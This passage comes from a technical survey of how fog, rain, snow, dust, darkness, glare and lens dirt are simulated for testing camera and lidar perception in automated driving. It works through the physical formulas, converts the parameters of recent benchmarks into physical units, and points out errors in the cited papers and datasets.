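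1. It calculates the distance to the sensor and reduces the point's intensity by the factor exp(−2αR).
2. It calculates the echo from the fog at steps of 10 centimetres between the sensor and the object, and finds the strongest value.
3. It compares the two echoes. If the object's is stronger, the point stays where it is, with its reduced intensity. If the fog's is stronger, the program moves the point along the beam to the distance of the fog echo and gives it that echo's intensity.

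The program multiplies the new distance by a random factor between 0.5 and 2. Without this factor, all the false points would lie on a circle around the sensor.

This calculation reproduces a pattern in real recordings. The fog echo is strongest a short way in front of the sensor, because it weakens with distance and because the receiver's field of view does not cover the air lit by the laser very close to the sensor. A wall or a hill at moderate range returns an even stronger echo, so the sensor still records its points. In directions with nothing solid nearby, the fog echo is the stronger one and produces false points. In one recorded scene with a hill on the left of the road and open ground on the right, the false points appeared only on the right.

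The backscatter coefficient, 0.046 divided by the visibility in metres, comes from *Influences of weather phenomena on automotive laser radar systems* by Rasshofer, Spies and Spies (2011). They found very good agreement between calculated and measured fog echoes at visibilities from about 50 to 200 metres. The reflectivity in the program has a weaker basis. Hahner and colleagues fitted it to make the simulated intensities resemble those in real fog. By their own definition, the value means that every object reflects a millionth of the light that hits it, while the darkest test plate used by Rasshofer and colleagues reflected 7 per cent. A user with a different lidar would probably have to fit the value again.

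Two fogs with the same visibility can also contain different droplets. Rasshofer and colleagues describe strong advection fog, which forms when moist air moves over a cold surface, as having 20 droplets per cubic centimetre, with a most common radius of 10 micrometres. Each droplet of this size removes about twice as much light as falls on its cross-section, which gives an extinction coefficient of about 0.028 per metre and an MOR of about 107 metres. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) calculates backscatter from droplet sizes like these using Mie theory, the exact solution for light scattered by a sphere. In strong advection fog, the simulated point clouds contained more points, and accuracy for cars dropped by about 10 per cent. In moderate fog, the results were similar to those from the simpler formula based on visibility. Visibility alone therefore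 seems to be enough for most purposes unless the fog is dense.

### Rain in a lidar point cloud

Raindrops are up to several hundred times larger than fog droplets and much rarer, so a model has to say how many there are of each size. The usual choice is the Marshall-Palmer distribution:

N(D) = 8000 exp(−4.1 R^(−0.21) D)

Here R is the rain rate in millimetres per hour, D is the diameter of a drop in millimetres, and N(D) is the number of drops per cubic metre of air and per millimetre of diameter. At 1 millimetre per hour, the formula gives about 1,950 drops in a cubic metre, of which on average only 0.5 are larger than 2 millimetres. Raising the rain rate to 10 millimetres per hour increases the total 1.6 times, to about 3,160, and the number larger than 2 millimetres nearly 40 times, to 20.

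The formula describes an average. Rasshofer and colleagues found that it does not hold for a lidar pulse, which is so short that the drops in its path can differ greatly from the average. They prefer the gamma distribution, which is more flexible.

*Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (Kilic, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) models small and large drops differently. Small drops only weaken the beam, so the program represents their average effect with an extinction coefficient, which it calculates from the drop sizes using Mie theory. A large drop close to the sensor can produce a false point, so the program places large drops at random.

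The inputs are a clean point cloud, a rain rate and some figures from the lidar's data sheet: its minimum and maximum range, its range accuracy and how fast its beam widens. For each point, the program calculates the volume of the cone-shaped beam between the sensor and the object. It draws the number of drops larger than 50 micrometres in that volume, then a position and a diameter for each. It compares the strongest echo from a drop with the echo from the object and with the weakest echo that the lidar can detect. There are three possible results:

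- Both echoes are too weak, and the point disappears.
- The drop's echo is stronger than the object's, and the point moves to the drop.
- Otherwise the point stays on the object, with a lower intensity and a small random error in its distance. The error grows as the echo gets weaker.

Drops near the sensor matter most because the beam is narrow there. The simulated beam widens by 3 millimetres per metre, so two metres from the sensor it is 6 millimetres wide, and a 2-millimetre drop covers a ninth of it. Water reflects only about 2 per cent of the light that hits it head-on, but the echo from this drop is about three times as strong as that from a surface 50 metres away that reflects half the light. In rain of 10 millimetres per hour, roughly one pulse in 2,600 hits a drop of at least that size in the first two metres. A lidar that sends out a million pulses per second would record a few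 hundred such false points every second.

The average weakening of the beam, by contrast, is small. Kilic and colleagues check their calculation against a formula that comes within 25 per cent of measurements in real rain:

α = 1.45 R^0.64 decibels per kilometre

Dividing by 4,343 converts this to the per-metre unit used for fog. At 10 millimetres per hour, α is about 0.0015 per metre, so the MOR is about 2 kilometres. An object 50 metres away still returns 86 per cent of the light it would return in clear air.

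The LISA paper has a sign error in its formula for a drop's distance. The formula multiplies the object's distance by r^(−1/3), where r is a random number between 0 and 1, which would put every drop behind the object. The exponent should be +1/3.

The detection threshold is a more serious problem. The program sets it from the lidar's maximum range, which is 120 metres for the sensor that recorded KITTI, a widely used driving dataset. With the printed threshold, the program removes a point 60 metres away if its reflectivity is below 0.225, even in completely dry air, although the real lidar recorded that point. Rain of 10 millimetres per hour raises this limit only to about 0.27, so rain may have little to do with the removal of many points. The program also breaks Drenkow and Unberath's requirement that a corruption at severity zero leave the data unchanged.

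The choice of simulator greatly affects the result. Kilic and colleagues tested the SECOND detector on driving scenes from Waymo, a robotaxi company. In clear weather, its average precision, a score that accounts for both missed and false detections, was 58 per cent. In simulated rain, it fell to 29 per cent with LISA, 51 per cent with an adapted fog model and 11 per cent with an older rain model.

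LISA's fog model leaves out the random drops because fog droplets are too small to produce strong echoes individually. It weakens the returns and deletes those below the threshold, so the point cloud ends at a certain distance, but it never adds false points. The program by Hahner and colleagues moves points towards the sensor and never deletes any. A detector that copes with one kind of simulated fog may therefore not have been tested on the main difficulty of the other, and real fog produces both false and missing points.

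### Rain in a camera image

A falling raindrop leaves a streak in the image because it moves during the exposure. A 2-millimetre drop falls at about 6.5 metres per second, so it moves 6.5 centimetres in a 10-millisecond exposure. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a drop 2 metres away leaves a streak about 32 pixels long and 1 pixel wide. The drop covers each point of the streak for only 0.3 milliseconds, about 3 per cent of the exposure, so most streaks are faint. They are most visible against a dark background, because a drop gathers light from a wide part of the surroundings, including the sky. A longer exposure makes streaks longer but no brighter relative to the background. A simulator that draws the same white lines on every image ignores this effect of the camera settings. The car's own motion also changes the direction and length of the streaks.

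At 20 metres the same drop would leave a streak 3 pixels long and a tenth of a pixel wide. One such streak is invisible, but many together form a pale veil. A program can add this veil with Koschmieder's law and the extinction coefficient of the rain. When rain falls at 10 millimetres per hour, an object 100 metres away keeps about 86 per cent of its contrast, so the veil is weak compared with fog. Drops on the lens can degrade the image more, but they belong in a model of the lens.

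Rain also leaves a film of water that fills the small hollows in the asphalt and makes the road surface more like a mirror. The road looks darker from most angles but reflects headlights, traffic lights and bright sky. Lane markings can disappear in the glare or seem to appear where there are none, as in Zhu's example of the lane-keeping system. These effects are difficult to add to a photograph because calculating them requires the slope and texture of the road and the position of every lamp, including those outside the picture. Computer-generated scenes contain this information, so the designer can make the road surface smoother and render the image again.

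A wet, mirror-like road reflects much of a lidar's light away from the sensor, so points on the ground go missing. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues, 2026) tests wet ground separately from fog and snow, which makes sense because a road can stay wet for hours after the rain stops.

Spray from other vehicles depends on the depth of water on the road, the speed of the traffic and the distance to the vehicle in front, so it cannot be predicted from the rain rate alone. Rasshofer and colleagues describe strong spray as 100 droplets per cubic centimetre with a most common radius of 4 micrometres. By the same calculation as for advection fog, this corresponds to an MOR of about 190 metres, though only in the cloud behind the vehicle. They found that drops near the road surface were very unevenly distributed, and that local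 conditions varied so much in space and time that prediction was very hard. In such cases they suggest recording real lidar signals and using the models only to scale them to other conditions.

### Snow and dust

Snow models have the same structure as rain models, but the particles vary more. Snowflake density ranges from 0.005 to 0.5 grams per cubic centimetre, and the flakes are too irregular for scattering theory based on spheres to be exact. Meteorologists give the snowfall rate in millimetres of melted water per hour, so the same rate can describe a few compact, wet flakes or many light, dry ones.

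Rasshofer and colleagues give two rough formulas for the extinction coefficient in decibels per kilometre, where R is the snowfall rate:

Dry snow: α = 15 R + 1

Wet snow: α = 2 R − 0.1

At 2 millimetres per hour, the meteorological optical range (MOR) is about 420 metres in dry snow and 3.3 kilometres in wet snow. In rain at the same rate, it would be nearly 6 kilometres. A simulator that takes only a snowfall rate therefore can't distinguish dry snow from wet. The formulas also fail for very light snow. At a snowfall rate of zero, the first gives an extinction of 1 decibel per kilometre and the second gives a negative value.

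Snowflakes near a lidar cause many false detections. During heavy snowfall, Rasshofer and colleagues measured up to 2.5 false detections per second for each square metre of ground within about 5 metres of a scanning lidar. The lidar's laser and receiver shared the same optics, which makes such detections more likely.

When the car is standing still, snowflakes appear in a camera image more often as blobs than as streaks, because they fall at only about 1 metre per second. They are white and block the view, whereas raindrops let light through. Settled snow also covers lane markings and kerbs, and can make a parked car look like part of a snowbank. A program that draws flakes over a summer photograph leaves out these effects of settled snow.

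Dust grains absorb part of the light, so dust differs from fog in colour, and the atmospheric light A should be brown or yellow. Dust also tends to form plumes, behind a vehicle or across part of a road, so a uniform β suits it even less well than it suits fog.

Measuring stations often report dust as a mass per cubic metre of air, and the conversion to visibility depends on the size of the grains. If each grain removes twice the light that its cross-section covers, then

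α = 1.5 M / (ρ r)

where M is the mass of dust per cubic metre of air, ρ is the density of the grains and r is their typical radius. One gram of mineral dust per cubic metre, in grains with a radius of 10 micrometres, gives an MOR of about 52 metres. If the radius is 5 micrometres, the same mass gives 26 metres. An engineer who knows only the mass cannot tell how far a camera will see.

### Why radar is less affected

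Car radar usually works at about 77 gigahertz, which is a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres. A fog droplet 20 micrometres across is about 200 times smaller than this, and particles so much smaller than the wavelength scatter very little. Dry dust has little effect on radar for the same reason. A typical car lidar has a wavelength of about 0.9 micrometres. The same fog droplet is more than 20 times larger than this and scatters the lidar's light strongly.

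Large raindrops are close in size to the radar's wavelength, so heavy rain weakens the radar signal and adds false echoes. It usually degrades radar far less than dense fog degrades lidar. Radar is useful alongside a camera or lidar in fog, but its data also need a weather model in heavy rain.

### Parameters and units in recent benchmarks

Sakaridis and colleagues used β values of 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06 per metre for their foggy photographs. These correspond to an MOR of about 600, 300, 150, 100 and 50 metres. Hahner and colleagues used the same values for lidar, so a camera image and a point cloud with the same β represent equally dense fog.

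*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reuses some of these numbers without keeping their meaning. It tests driving systems built on vision-language models, neural networks that process both images and text, and defines easy, medium and hard versions of each weather condition. *RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026), another recent benchmark, applies fog to camera images at three levels. The table converts both benchmarks' settings, using the formulas above for rain and dry snow.

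| Benchmark and sensor | Condition | Values as printed | Meaning in physical units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues, lidar | Fog | 0.005, 0.02, 0.06, described as MOR | Extinction per metre; MOR 600, 150, 50 m |
| Liao and colleagues, lidar | Rain | 0.20, 1.5625, 7.29, no unit | Probably mm per hour; MOR 25, 6.7, 2.5 km |
| Liao and colleagues, lidar | Snow | 0.20, 1.5625, 7.29, no unit | Probably mm of water per hour; MOR 3.3 km, 530 m, 120 m if dry |
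| Liao and colleagues, camera | Fog | Software settings 1, 3, 5 with a grey layer of 10, 30, 50% | None |
| Liao and colleagues, camera | Rain | Density 0.01, 0.10, 0.20 | None |
| Zhuo and colleagues, camera | Fog | Density 0.3, 1.2, 1.5, no unit | MOR 10, 2.5, 2 m if per metre |

*RoboDriveVLM* wrongly describes its lidar fog values as optical ranges. In metres, they would mean that a beam fades to 5 per cent within 5 millimetres in the easy version and 6 centimetres in the hard one. A longer range means thinner fog, so the hard version would also be less foggy than the easy one. Liao and colleagues use the program by Hahner and colleagues, which lists all three values as extinction coefficients, so the error is almost certainly only in the description.

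The rain values are printed without a unit, but LISA takes millimetres per hour. If the values use that unit, even the hard rain, at 7.29 millimetres per hour, is not especially heavy, because Kilic and colleagues call 10 millimetres per hour moderate. It would reduce the lidar return from an object 50 metres away by about 11 per cent, whereas the hard fog reduces it by 99.75 per cent.

Kilic and colleagues drew LISA's rain rates from an exponential distribution with a rate parameter of 0.05, which they give in millimetres per hour. That parameter is one divided by the mean, so its unit should be hours per millimetre. The mean rain rate would then be 20 millimetres per hour, more than twice the hardest setting in *RoboDriveVLM*.

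For the camera, Liao and colleagues use ready-made image filters whose settings have no physical meaning. Their benchmark pairs a camera image in "hard" fog with a point cloud in "hard" fog, but nothing ensures that the two show the same fog. This matters to designers of systems that combine the sensors, who want to know whether one sensor can compensate for the other in the same weather.

Zhuo and colleagues use a model based on transmission but give no unit for the fog density. If the density is per metre, even their mildest fog would have a meteorological optical range (MOR) of only about 10 metres and would hide most of the scene. More likely, the program rescales distances. If it sets the distance to the farthest object to 1, and that object is 100 metres away, the three densities give MORs of about 1,000, 250 and 200 metres, which are 100 times longer than under the per-metre reading.

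Some studies describe their simulated weather only by a severity level. In *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2026) train detectors with simulated rain and snow at "severity level 4 of 5". To work out how often such rain falls, an engineer would first have to find the rain rate that the simulation software uses for level 4.

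## How darkness and glare are modelled

At night, most of a scene sends too little light to the camera, while a headlamp in the same image may send far more than the sensor can measure. A simulation has to handle both extremes, but a finished photograph contains little information about either.

### Why a dimmed photograph is a poor model of night

The simplest way to simulate darkness is to multiply every pixel of a finished photograph by a number below one. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026), a set of artificially degraded driving videos, does this for "underexposure" and adds noise for "low light".

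Halving a pixel value in a finished image corresponds to cutting the light to 22 per cent, because the camera has already applied a display curve, usually with an exponent of 2.2, that brightens dark tones. Dimming the image this way also shrinks its noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same, whereas a real night image has a lower one. Adding noise to the finished image only partly corrects this, because a camera's image processor changes the noise after the sensor has produced it, as *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) points out.

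Darkening a daytime image also leaves its light sources unchanged. A dimmed afternoon street still has shadows from the sun, and the headlamps are still off. *DarkDriving* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) criticises darkened daytime images for missing the changes in vehicle and street lighting.

### A better model

A sensor element turns incoming photons into electrons, and the camera measures their number. *Multitask AET with Orthogonal Tangent Regularity for Dark Object Detection* (2022) simulates darkness at this stage. The procedure, written in electrons, is:

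1. Undo the display curve, by raising each pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1) to the power 2.2, and reverse the colour corrections.
2. Convert the result to electrons and multiply by k, the share of the light that remains.
3. Add shot noise. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that should collect N electrons collects a number that varies around N with a standard deviation of √N.
4. Add read noise, which comes from the readout circuit. It has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of r electrons, whatever the brightness.
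5. Amplify the signal, round it to whole numbers and cut off anything above the maximum.
6. Process the image again, with white balance, colour correction and the display curve.

The noise in the 2022 paper's formula should have a mean of zero. The printed formula sets the mean equal to the dimmed signal and then adds the noise to that signal, which would double the brightness.

The signal-to-noise ratio of a pixel is

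SNR = N / √(N + r²)

With read noise of r = 5 electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 31 at a signal of 1,000 electrons and about 5 at 45. This drop in signal is 4.47 stops, where each stop halves the light. Dimming the finished picture in software would leave the ratio at 31.

*ISETHDR* (Liu, Shah and Wandell, 2024) estimates that a typical small pixel collects only a few dozen photons in 16 milliseconds from large parts of a night street. Suppose a pedestrian's coat is 10 per cent brighter than the background. If the background produces 1,000 electrons per pixel, the difference is 100 electrons, three times the noise. If it produces 45, the difference is 4.5, about half the noise. Averaging over 100 pixels cuts the noise to a tenth, so a nearby pedestrian, who covers more pixels, may remain detectable when a distant one does not.

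Many programs replace both kinds of noise with a single bell curve. *ELVIS* (2025) warns that this fails in very low light. A pixel that collects 2 electrons on average will collect none about 14 per cent of the time, but the bell curve for shot noise gives it a negative count, which is impossible, about 8 per cent of the time. *Dancing under the stars* (2022) adds rounding error and noise shared by whole rows of pixels, both of which matter more as the signal shrinks.

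None of these steps changes where the light comes from. Liu and colleagues do that with 2,000 computer-generated road scenes. They render each scene four times, lit only by the sky, by headlights, by street lamps or by other lamps. Light adds up, so a weighted sum of the four versions gives the scene at any time of day:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + w₄L₄

For night, the program reduces the weight of the sky by several orders of magnitude and leaves the lamps on.

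### How much the camera's gain matters

In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) tested how gain (the amplification of the sensor's signal) affects person detection in the dark. They started from raw images, the sensor's measurements before processing, so they did not have to undo the curve applied to images for display. For each of 500 brightly lit people, they produced darker copies at a series of light levels. They measured detection by mean average precision (mAP), here average precision averaged over increasingly strict requirements for the position of the detected box.

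In bright light the detector's score was about 0.30. At 43 electrons per pixel it fell to 0.18 with fixed gain, but only to 0.28 when the gain was raised to compensate. With fixed gain the detector found no people at 3 electrons per pixel, while with raised gain it scored 0.19 at 2. Raising the gain does not recover lost photons, so much of the failure came from giving the detector darker images than it was trained on.

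Pais and colleagues also compared simulated images with real low-light images of people of similar size. The real images scored 0.30, and the simulation with noise and raised gain scored 0.31. Without added noise, the simulation scored 0.33 with raised gain and 0.26 without it. At these light levels, getting the gain wrong caused at least as much error as leaving out the noise. The images came from a Sony stills camera, and the detector's training data included low-light scenes, so a car camera with smaller pixels and a detector trained only on daytime images could do much worse.

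A longer exposure adds motion blur. Aher's night videos use an exposure of 1/40 second, during which a pedestrian walking across the view at 1.5 metres per second moves almost 4 centimetres. At a distance of 10 metres, this movement blurs the person by about 4 pixels in a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A program that darkens a sharp daytime image would have to add this blur separately.

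### Search drones in simulated and real darkness

In *AegisBench*, a benchmark for drones that search for missing people, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested detectors at three levels of low light. They used the HERIDAL dataset, which has 337 people in 101 test images taken high above wilderness, and the SARD dataset, which has 1,097 people in 862 test images taken on lower flights over staged rescue scenes. They trained three detectors of different designs on clear images. They also set each detector's confidence threshold on clear images, as an operator would before a mission.

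The simulation undoes the display curve, reduces the light, adds a slight blue tint and both kinds of noise, and then reapplies the curve. The table gives recall, the share of people found.

| Dataset and detector | Clear | 1.60 stops | 2.94 stops | 4.47 stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERIDAL, Faster R-CNN | 0.745 | 0.451 | 0.110 | 0.000 |
| HERIDAL, RT-DETR | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| HERIDAL, YOLOv11 | 0.769 | 0.047 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
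| SARD, Faster R-CNN | 0.879 | 0.419 | 0.077 | 0.000 |
| SARD, RT-DETR | 0.888 | 0.260 | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| SARD, YOLOv11 | 0.891 | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.000 |

The confidence threshold does not explain the zeros, because average precision, which covers all thresholds, was also 0.010 or less at the darkest level. An operator would get no sign of the failure, since the detector's output is the same when it misses everyone as when no one is there. Vinaykumar and Kamasani therefore suggest measuring ambient light on the drone and warning the operator.

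The zeros are probably too pessimistic for a real camera that has lost 4.47 stops, because the program leaves the picture dark instead of raising the gain, and its noise seems very strong. The read noise at the darkest level is 0.028, apparently on a scale where white in the clear picture is 1. White falls to 0.045 at that level, so a white surface has noise equal to 62 per cent of its signal, and a surface a fifth as bright has noise three times its signal. The 45-electron pixel in the example above had lost the same amount of light but still had a signal five times its noise. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not test the darkness, the noise and the tint separately, and they list this as an open question.

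When also tested on 300 real night images from VisDrone, another drone dataset, the SARD-trained YOLOv11 found 2 of 759 people. This matches the simulated result, but VisDrone's night images show lit city streets, whereas the detector was trained on staged rescue scenes. Without a test on daytime VisDrone images, it is unclear how much of the failure came from darkness and how much from the change of scene.

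Training on the two milder levels raised recall at the darkest level to between 0.06 and 0.19, depending on the detector. On the real night images, the retrained YOLOv11 found 4 people instead of 2. The improvement in simulation therefore did not transfer, but without a daytime test it is unclear whether darkness was the main obstacle.

### Night on real roads

Detectors lose much of their accuracy on real roads at night. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime images from the driving dataset BDD100K and tested them on fog, rain, snow and night images from another dataset, ACDC. Average precision fell by up to 62.9 per cent at night. Part of that fall comes from the change of dataset, but darkness probably added a substantial loss of its own, because the change affects all four conditions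 and even the least robust detector kept 69 per cent of its clear-day score on average across them.

Wang and colleagues collected day and night images that differed mainly in lighting. An automated car followed the same routes on a closed test field by day and by night, past parked cars in fixed positions. This produced 9,538 pairs of images aligned to within centimetres. A YOLOv11 detector trained on general photographs had an average precision of 0.316 on the night images. Further training on the daytime images from the same field lowered its precision at night to 0.166.

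Brightening the night images with a network trained on the aligned pairs raised the lower score to 0.550, so the images still contained much of the information needed for detection. Wang and colleagues give no daytime score for comparison. The car also drove at about 9 miles per hour to avoid motion blur, which would be worse at normal speeds.

### Glare inside the camera

A bright light affects an image in three ways:

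- It saturates pixels. Once a pixel reaches its maximum, any further light goes unrecorded, and the area turns white.
- It scatters off dust, scratches and the edge of the aperture, which lays a veil of light over other parts of the image and lowers their contrast.
- It reflects between lens surfaces and forms ghosts, which are bright spots or discs where the scene has no light source.

The veil has a simple effect on contrast. If an object has brightness L and its background B, their contrast is (L − B) / B. A veil V adds the same amount to both, so the contrast becomes

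C = (L − B) / (B + V)

If the background produces 100 electrons per pixel and a pedestrian produces 150, a veil of 1,000 electrons from glare lowers the contrast from 0.5 to 0.045. By day, when the background and pedestrian produce 10,000 and 15,000 electrons, the same veil would lower it only to 0.45. The veil from glare depends on where the object appears in the image relative to the lamp, whereas the veil from fog depends on the object's distance.

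Subtracting the veil afterwards restores the contrast but not the image quality, because the shot noise from the veil's photons remains. With 5 electrons of read noise, the pedestrian's 50 extra electrons are 4.5 times the total noise without the veil but only 1.5 times with it.

Ghosts can matter at night even though lens coatings suppress them. A coated surface typically reflects less than 1 per cent of the light, and a ghost forms after two reflections, so it carries less than a ten-thousandth of the lamp's light. But Liu and colleagues note that a lamp can be 100,000 times brighter than the dark areas near it. A concentrated ghost could then be up to ten times as bright as those areas, though most ghosts are blurred and so fainter.

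Glare is linear, meaning that doubling the incoming light doubles the scattered light. A program can therefore describe scattering with a glare spread function, the pattern that a single point of light makes across the image. It replaces every point in the scene with this pattern, scaled to the point's brightness, and adds the patterns up (a convolution). Liu and colleagues calculate the pattern P from the lens:

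P = |F(a e^(iφ))|²

F is the Fourier transform, a describes the shape of the aperture and the dust and scratches, and φ describes the lens's focusing errors. The program applies the pattern before it adds noise and clips saturated pixels. It does not simulate ghosts.

Many datasets add flare by pasting a ready-made picture of it onto a photograph. A headlamp in the photograph is already saturated, so its true brightness is unknown, and the pasted flare may be far too weak or too strong. The light source can also lie just outside the frame, as *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) notes, and then the photograph does not show it.

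Lidar is also subject to glare. According to *Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (2026), scattered light from a bright surface arrives at a time that depends on the distance to that surface. A false point can therefore appear at a similar distance but in a different direction.

### Low sun and oncoming headlights

A low sun ahead of the car saturates part of the image and lowers the contrast of the rest. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) describes how the sun's reflection off the road also hides lane markings, especially white and dashed ones. A simulation that brightens only the sky leaves out this reflection. *GLARE* (2022), a collection of images of real traffic signs in strong sunlight, reports that detectors trained on signs without glare performed much worse on these images, and that training on images with glare helped considerably.

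Oncoming headlights can hide whatever is next to them. Liu and colleagues photographed a night road with a phone camera and simulated a similar scene. As the exposure rose from 5 to 40 milliseconds, a cyclist and a motorcyclist became easier to see, but at the longest exposure, flare from the headlights behind them covered much of both. No single exposure suits both the dark parts of a scene like this and the area around the lamps.

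Some sensors address this by putting a large and a small light detector in every pixel. In simulation, the small detector kept the motorcyclist visible inside the flare. Across the whole dataset, though, the design raised the average score for people only slightly, from 0.224 to 0.244, and left the score for cars at 0.39. An average over many night scenes can therefore hide a large effect in the few scenes with severe glare.

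Glare can create false detections as well as hide objects. Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulated sunlight glinting on flood water. At the strongest glare level, Faster R-CNN's false alarms on SARD rose from 33 to 655.

### Tunnel exits and changing light

Because automatic exposure relies on images already taken, it lags behind sudden changes in light. Gamache, Lavertu and colleagues (2026), in *Bracketing Shows the Way*, drove a remote-controlled car out of a tunnel, from 30 lux into 80,000 lux, a jump of 11.4 stops. The images became almost completely white for about a second.

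Saturation slows the correction. If the software's target is an average brightness of 18 per cent of the maximum, a completely white image measures only 2.5 stops too bright, however large the true error. If the software corrects by 2.5 stops per image, it produces four almost white images before it gets close to the right exposure.

The car's camera took only 4 images per second, to imitate the distance a road car covers between images at 32 metres per second. The white second therefore contained about four images. A camera taking 30 images per second would record four in 0.13 seconds, during which a car at that speed travels about 4 metres. The lag could be longer if the software adjusts more slowly.

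The tunnel entrance caused no comparable problem because the light fell more gradually. *JOCA* (2025) simulated abrupt switches between day and night, and automatic exposure also often saturated the image when the scene turned bright. After a switch to darkness, performance was about the same as in constant darkness.

The camera can also fail while the car is still inside the tunnel. *Zeus* (2020) describes a student-built self-driving car that had detected green traffic lights beyond a 10-metre tunnel. Once it drove in, the camera adjusted to the dark walls and overexposed the scene outside, and the car slowed unnecessarily.

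A model that degrades one image at a time can produce a white frame, but it cannot show how many white frames occur in a row or how the camera's response to one frame changes the next. Modelling these effects requires simulated video with the exposure software in the loop.

Flashing lights also have to be modelled with video. For *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 to film a parked car with its emergency lights off and then flashing. They ran general-purpose detectors on the video because they had no access to Tesla's own. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence that they had found a car stayed above 0.9. With the lights flashing in the dark, it swung from frame to frame and at times fell below 0.4 in three of the four detectors. A single frame could therefore produce either a confident detection or a miss, depending on when it was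 taken. Adding software that tracks objects across frames did not solve the problem.

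## How lens dirt and sensor ageing are modelled

Mud on a lens stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves behind it. A scratch or a defective pixel stays until someone repairs or replaces the part. A model of these conditions therefore has to include how long they last as well as how they affect a single image.

### What different kinds of dirt do

Lens soiling is any matter on the outer surface of a sensor. Its effect depends on whether it blocks, scatters or bends light.

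| Matter | Effect on a camera | Effect on a lidar window |
|---|---|---|
| Dried mud | Hides part of the image completely | Removes every point in a fixed range of directions |
| Thin dust film | Lowers contrast and spreads glare | Weakens all returns, so dark and distant objects disappear first |
| Water drops | Bend light, so each drop shows a small, distorted view of the scene | Bend the beam, so points go missing or appear in the wrong place |
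| Ice | Blurs or hides large areas, depending on its thickness | Absorbs and scatters the pulse, sometimes straight back into the sensor |
| Condensation | Blurs and fades the whole image | Weakens returns across the whole window |

Condensation can also form inside the housing, where no wiper or washer reaches it.

A lidar's light passes through the dirt twice, so a dust film that lets 80 per cent of the light through each way reduces the return to 64 per cent of its usual strength. In clear air, the return from a large surface falls with the square of its distance, so the lidar's maximum range falls to 80 per cent of its usual value, for example from 120 to 96 metres.

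The effect of water drops on a sensor's surface also depends on the sensor's design. In tests described in *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021), drops did not affect a lidar whose whole housing rotates, because the rotation threw the water off.

Benchmarks often merge these kinds of dirt. Aher, for example, has a single "lens occlusion" corruption for both water drops and debris.

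### Blending dirt into an image

The usual corruption operator for soiling blends the clean image with a picture of the dirt:

I′ = (1 − m) I + m D

I is the clean image and D is the brightness and colour of the dirt. The mask m gives the opacity of the dirt at each pixel, from 0 (clean) to 1 (opaque). Suppose a pedestrian has a brightness of 150 and the background 100. Behind dirt with a brightness of 60 and an opacity of 0.8, these values become 78 and 68, so the difference between them shrinks from 50 to 10.

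The formula has the same form as Koschmieder's law for fog, with 1 − m in place of the transmission. But m does not depend on the distance to the object, so the program needs no depth map.

The mask needs soft edges because the camera focuses far beyond its own lens. Light from each point in the scene enters across the whole aperture, and a small speck blocks only part of it. If the aperture is 2 millimetres wide, a 1-millimetre speck on the lens blocks at most a quarter of the light from any point, so drawing small, solid black dots on an image does not simulate real specks.

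Some programs draw the masks from simple shapes. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (Hefny, Dantu and Ko, 2026) describes software for testing programs that work out a camera's position from its images. To imitate soiling, the software scatters particles over the image and keeps the pattern fixed from frame to frame. Users set fog as a visibility in metres and rain in millimetres per hour, but soiling as a number of particles (80 in the printed example), which means little without their size and opacity. The example also lists soiling before rain. If the software applies the effects in that order, it draws the rain in front of the dirt, although real rain falls behind dirt on the lens.

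Other masks come from photographs of dirty lenses, or from neural networks trained on such photographs. Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Get Dirty*, generate them as follows:

1. A network called CycleGAN turns a clean image into a soiled one. It learns to do this from separate collections of clean and soiled images.
2. A second network marks the dirt in the result.
3. The program blurs these marks to produce the mask m.
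4. It blends the soiled image into the clean one through the mask.

The last step is necessary because CycleGAN also changes parts of the image that should stay clean. An extended version, DirtyGAN, creates new mask shapes by mixing two real ones. It encodes the two masks as short lists of numbers, z₁ and z₂, and converts the mixture αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂ back into a mask. Gradually changing α produces a moving mask, which could represent running water.

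Simple blending suits mud better than water, because a drop on the lens refracts light from other parts of the scene. *Learning from synthetic photorealistic raindrop for single image raindrop removal* (2026) uses a physical model of drops on glass instead. Its dataset has about 30,000 images based on Cityscapes, with pixel-level masks of the drops.

### SoilingNet, WoodScape and later datasets

Much of the early work came from Valeo, a maker of car parts. In *SoilingNet*, Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues (2019) collected 76,448 images from cameras on the outside of cars, and annotators drew polygons around the dirt. They labelled an area "opaque" if nobody could tell what was behind it and "transparent" if it was blurred or distorted but the colours of the scene were still recognisable. The labels therefore describe visibility rather than material, so a large splash of water can count as opaque.

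*TiledSoilingNet* (2020) divides the image into tiles and estimates how much of each tile is dirty. This coverage is a more useful severity parameter than a single clean-or-dirty label for the whole image, because a vehicle may still be able to use the clean part.

Valeo released 5,000 of the soiling images as part of WoodScape, a public dataset from wide-angle car cameras. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) found that the images come in runs of seven or eight from the same scene and camera, and that the published split puts images from the same run into both the training and test sets. A network can therefore score well on the test by recognising scenes from its training set. They also found clear labelling errors in 685 images, ambiguous labels in 519 and inconsistent labels in about 1,375. If these groups do not overlap, they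 make up about half of the public images.

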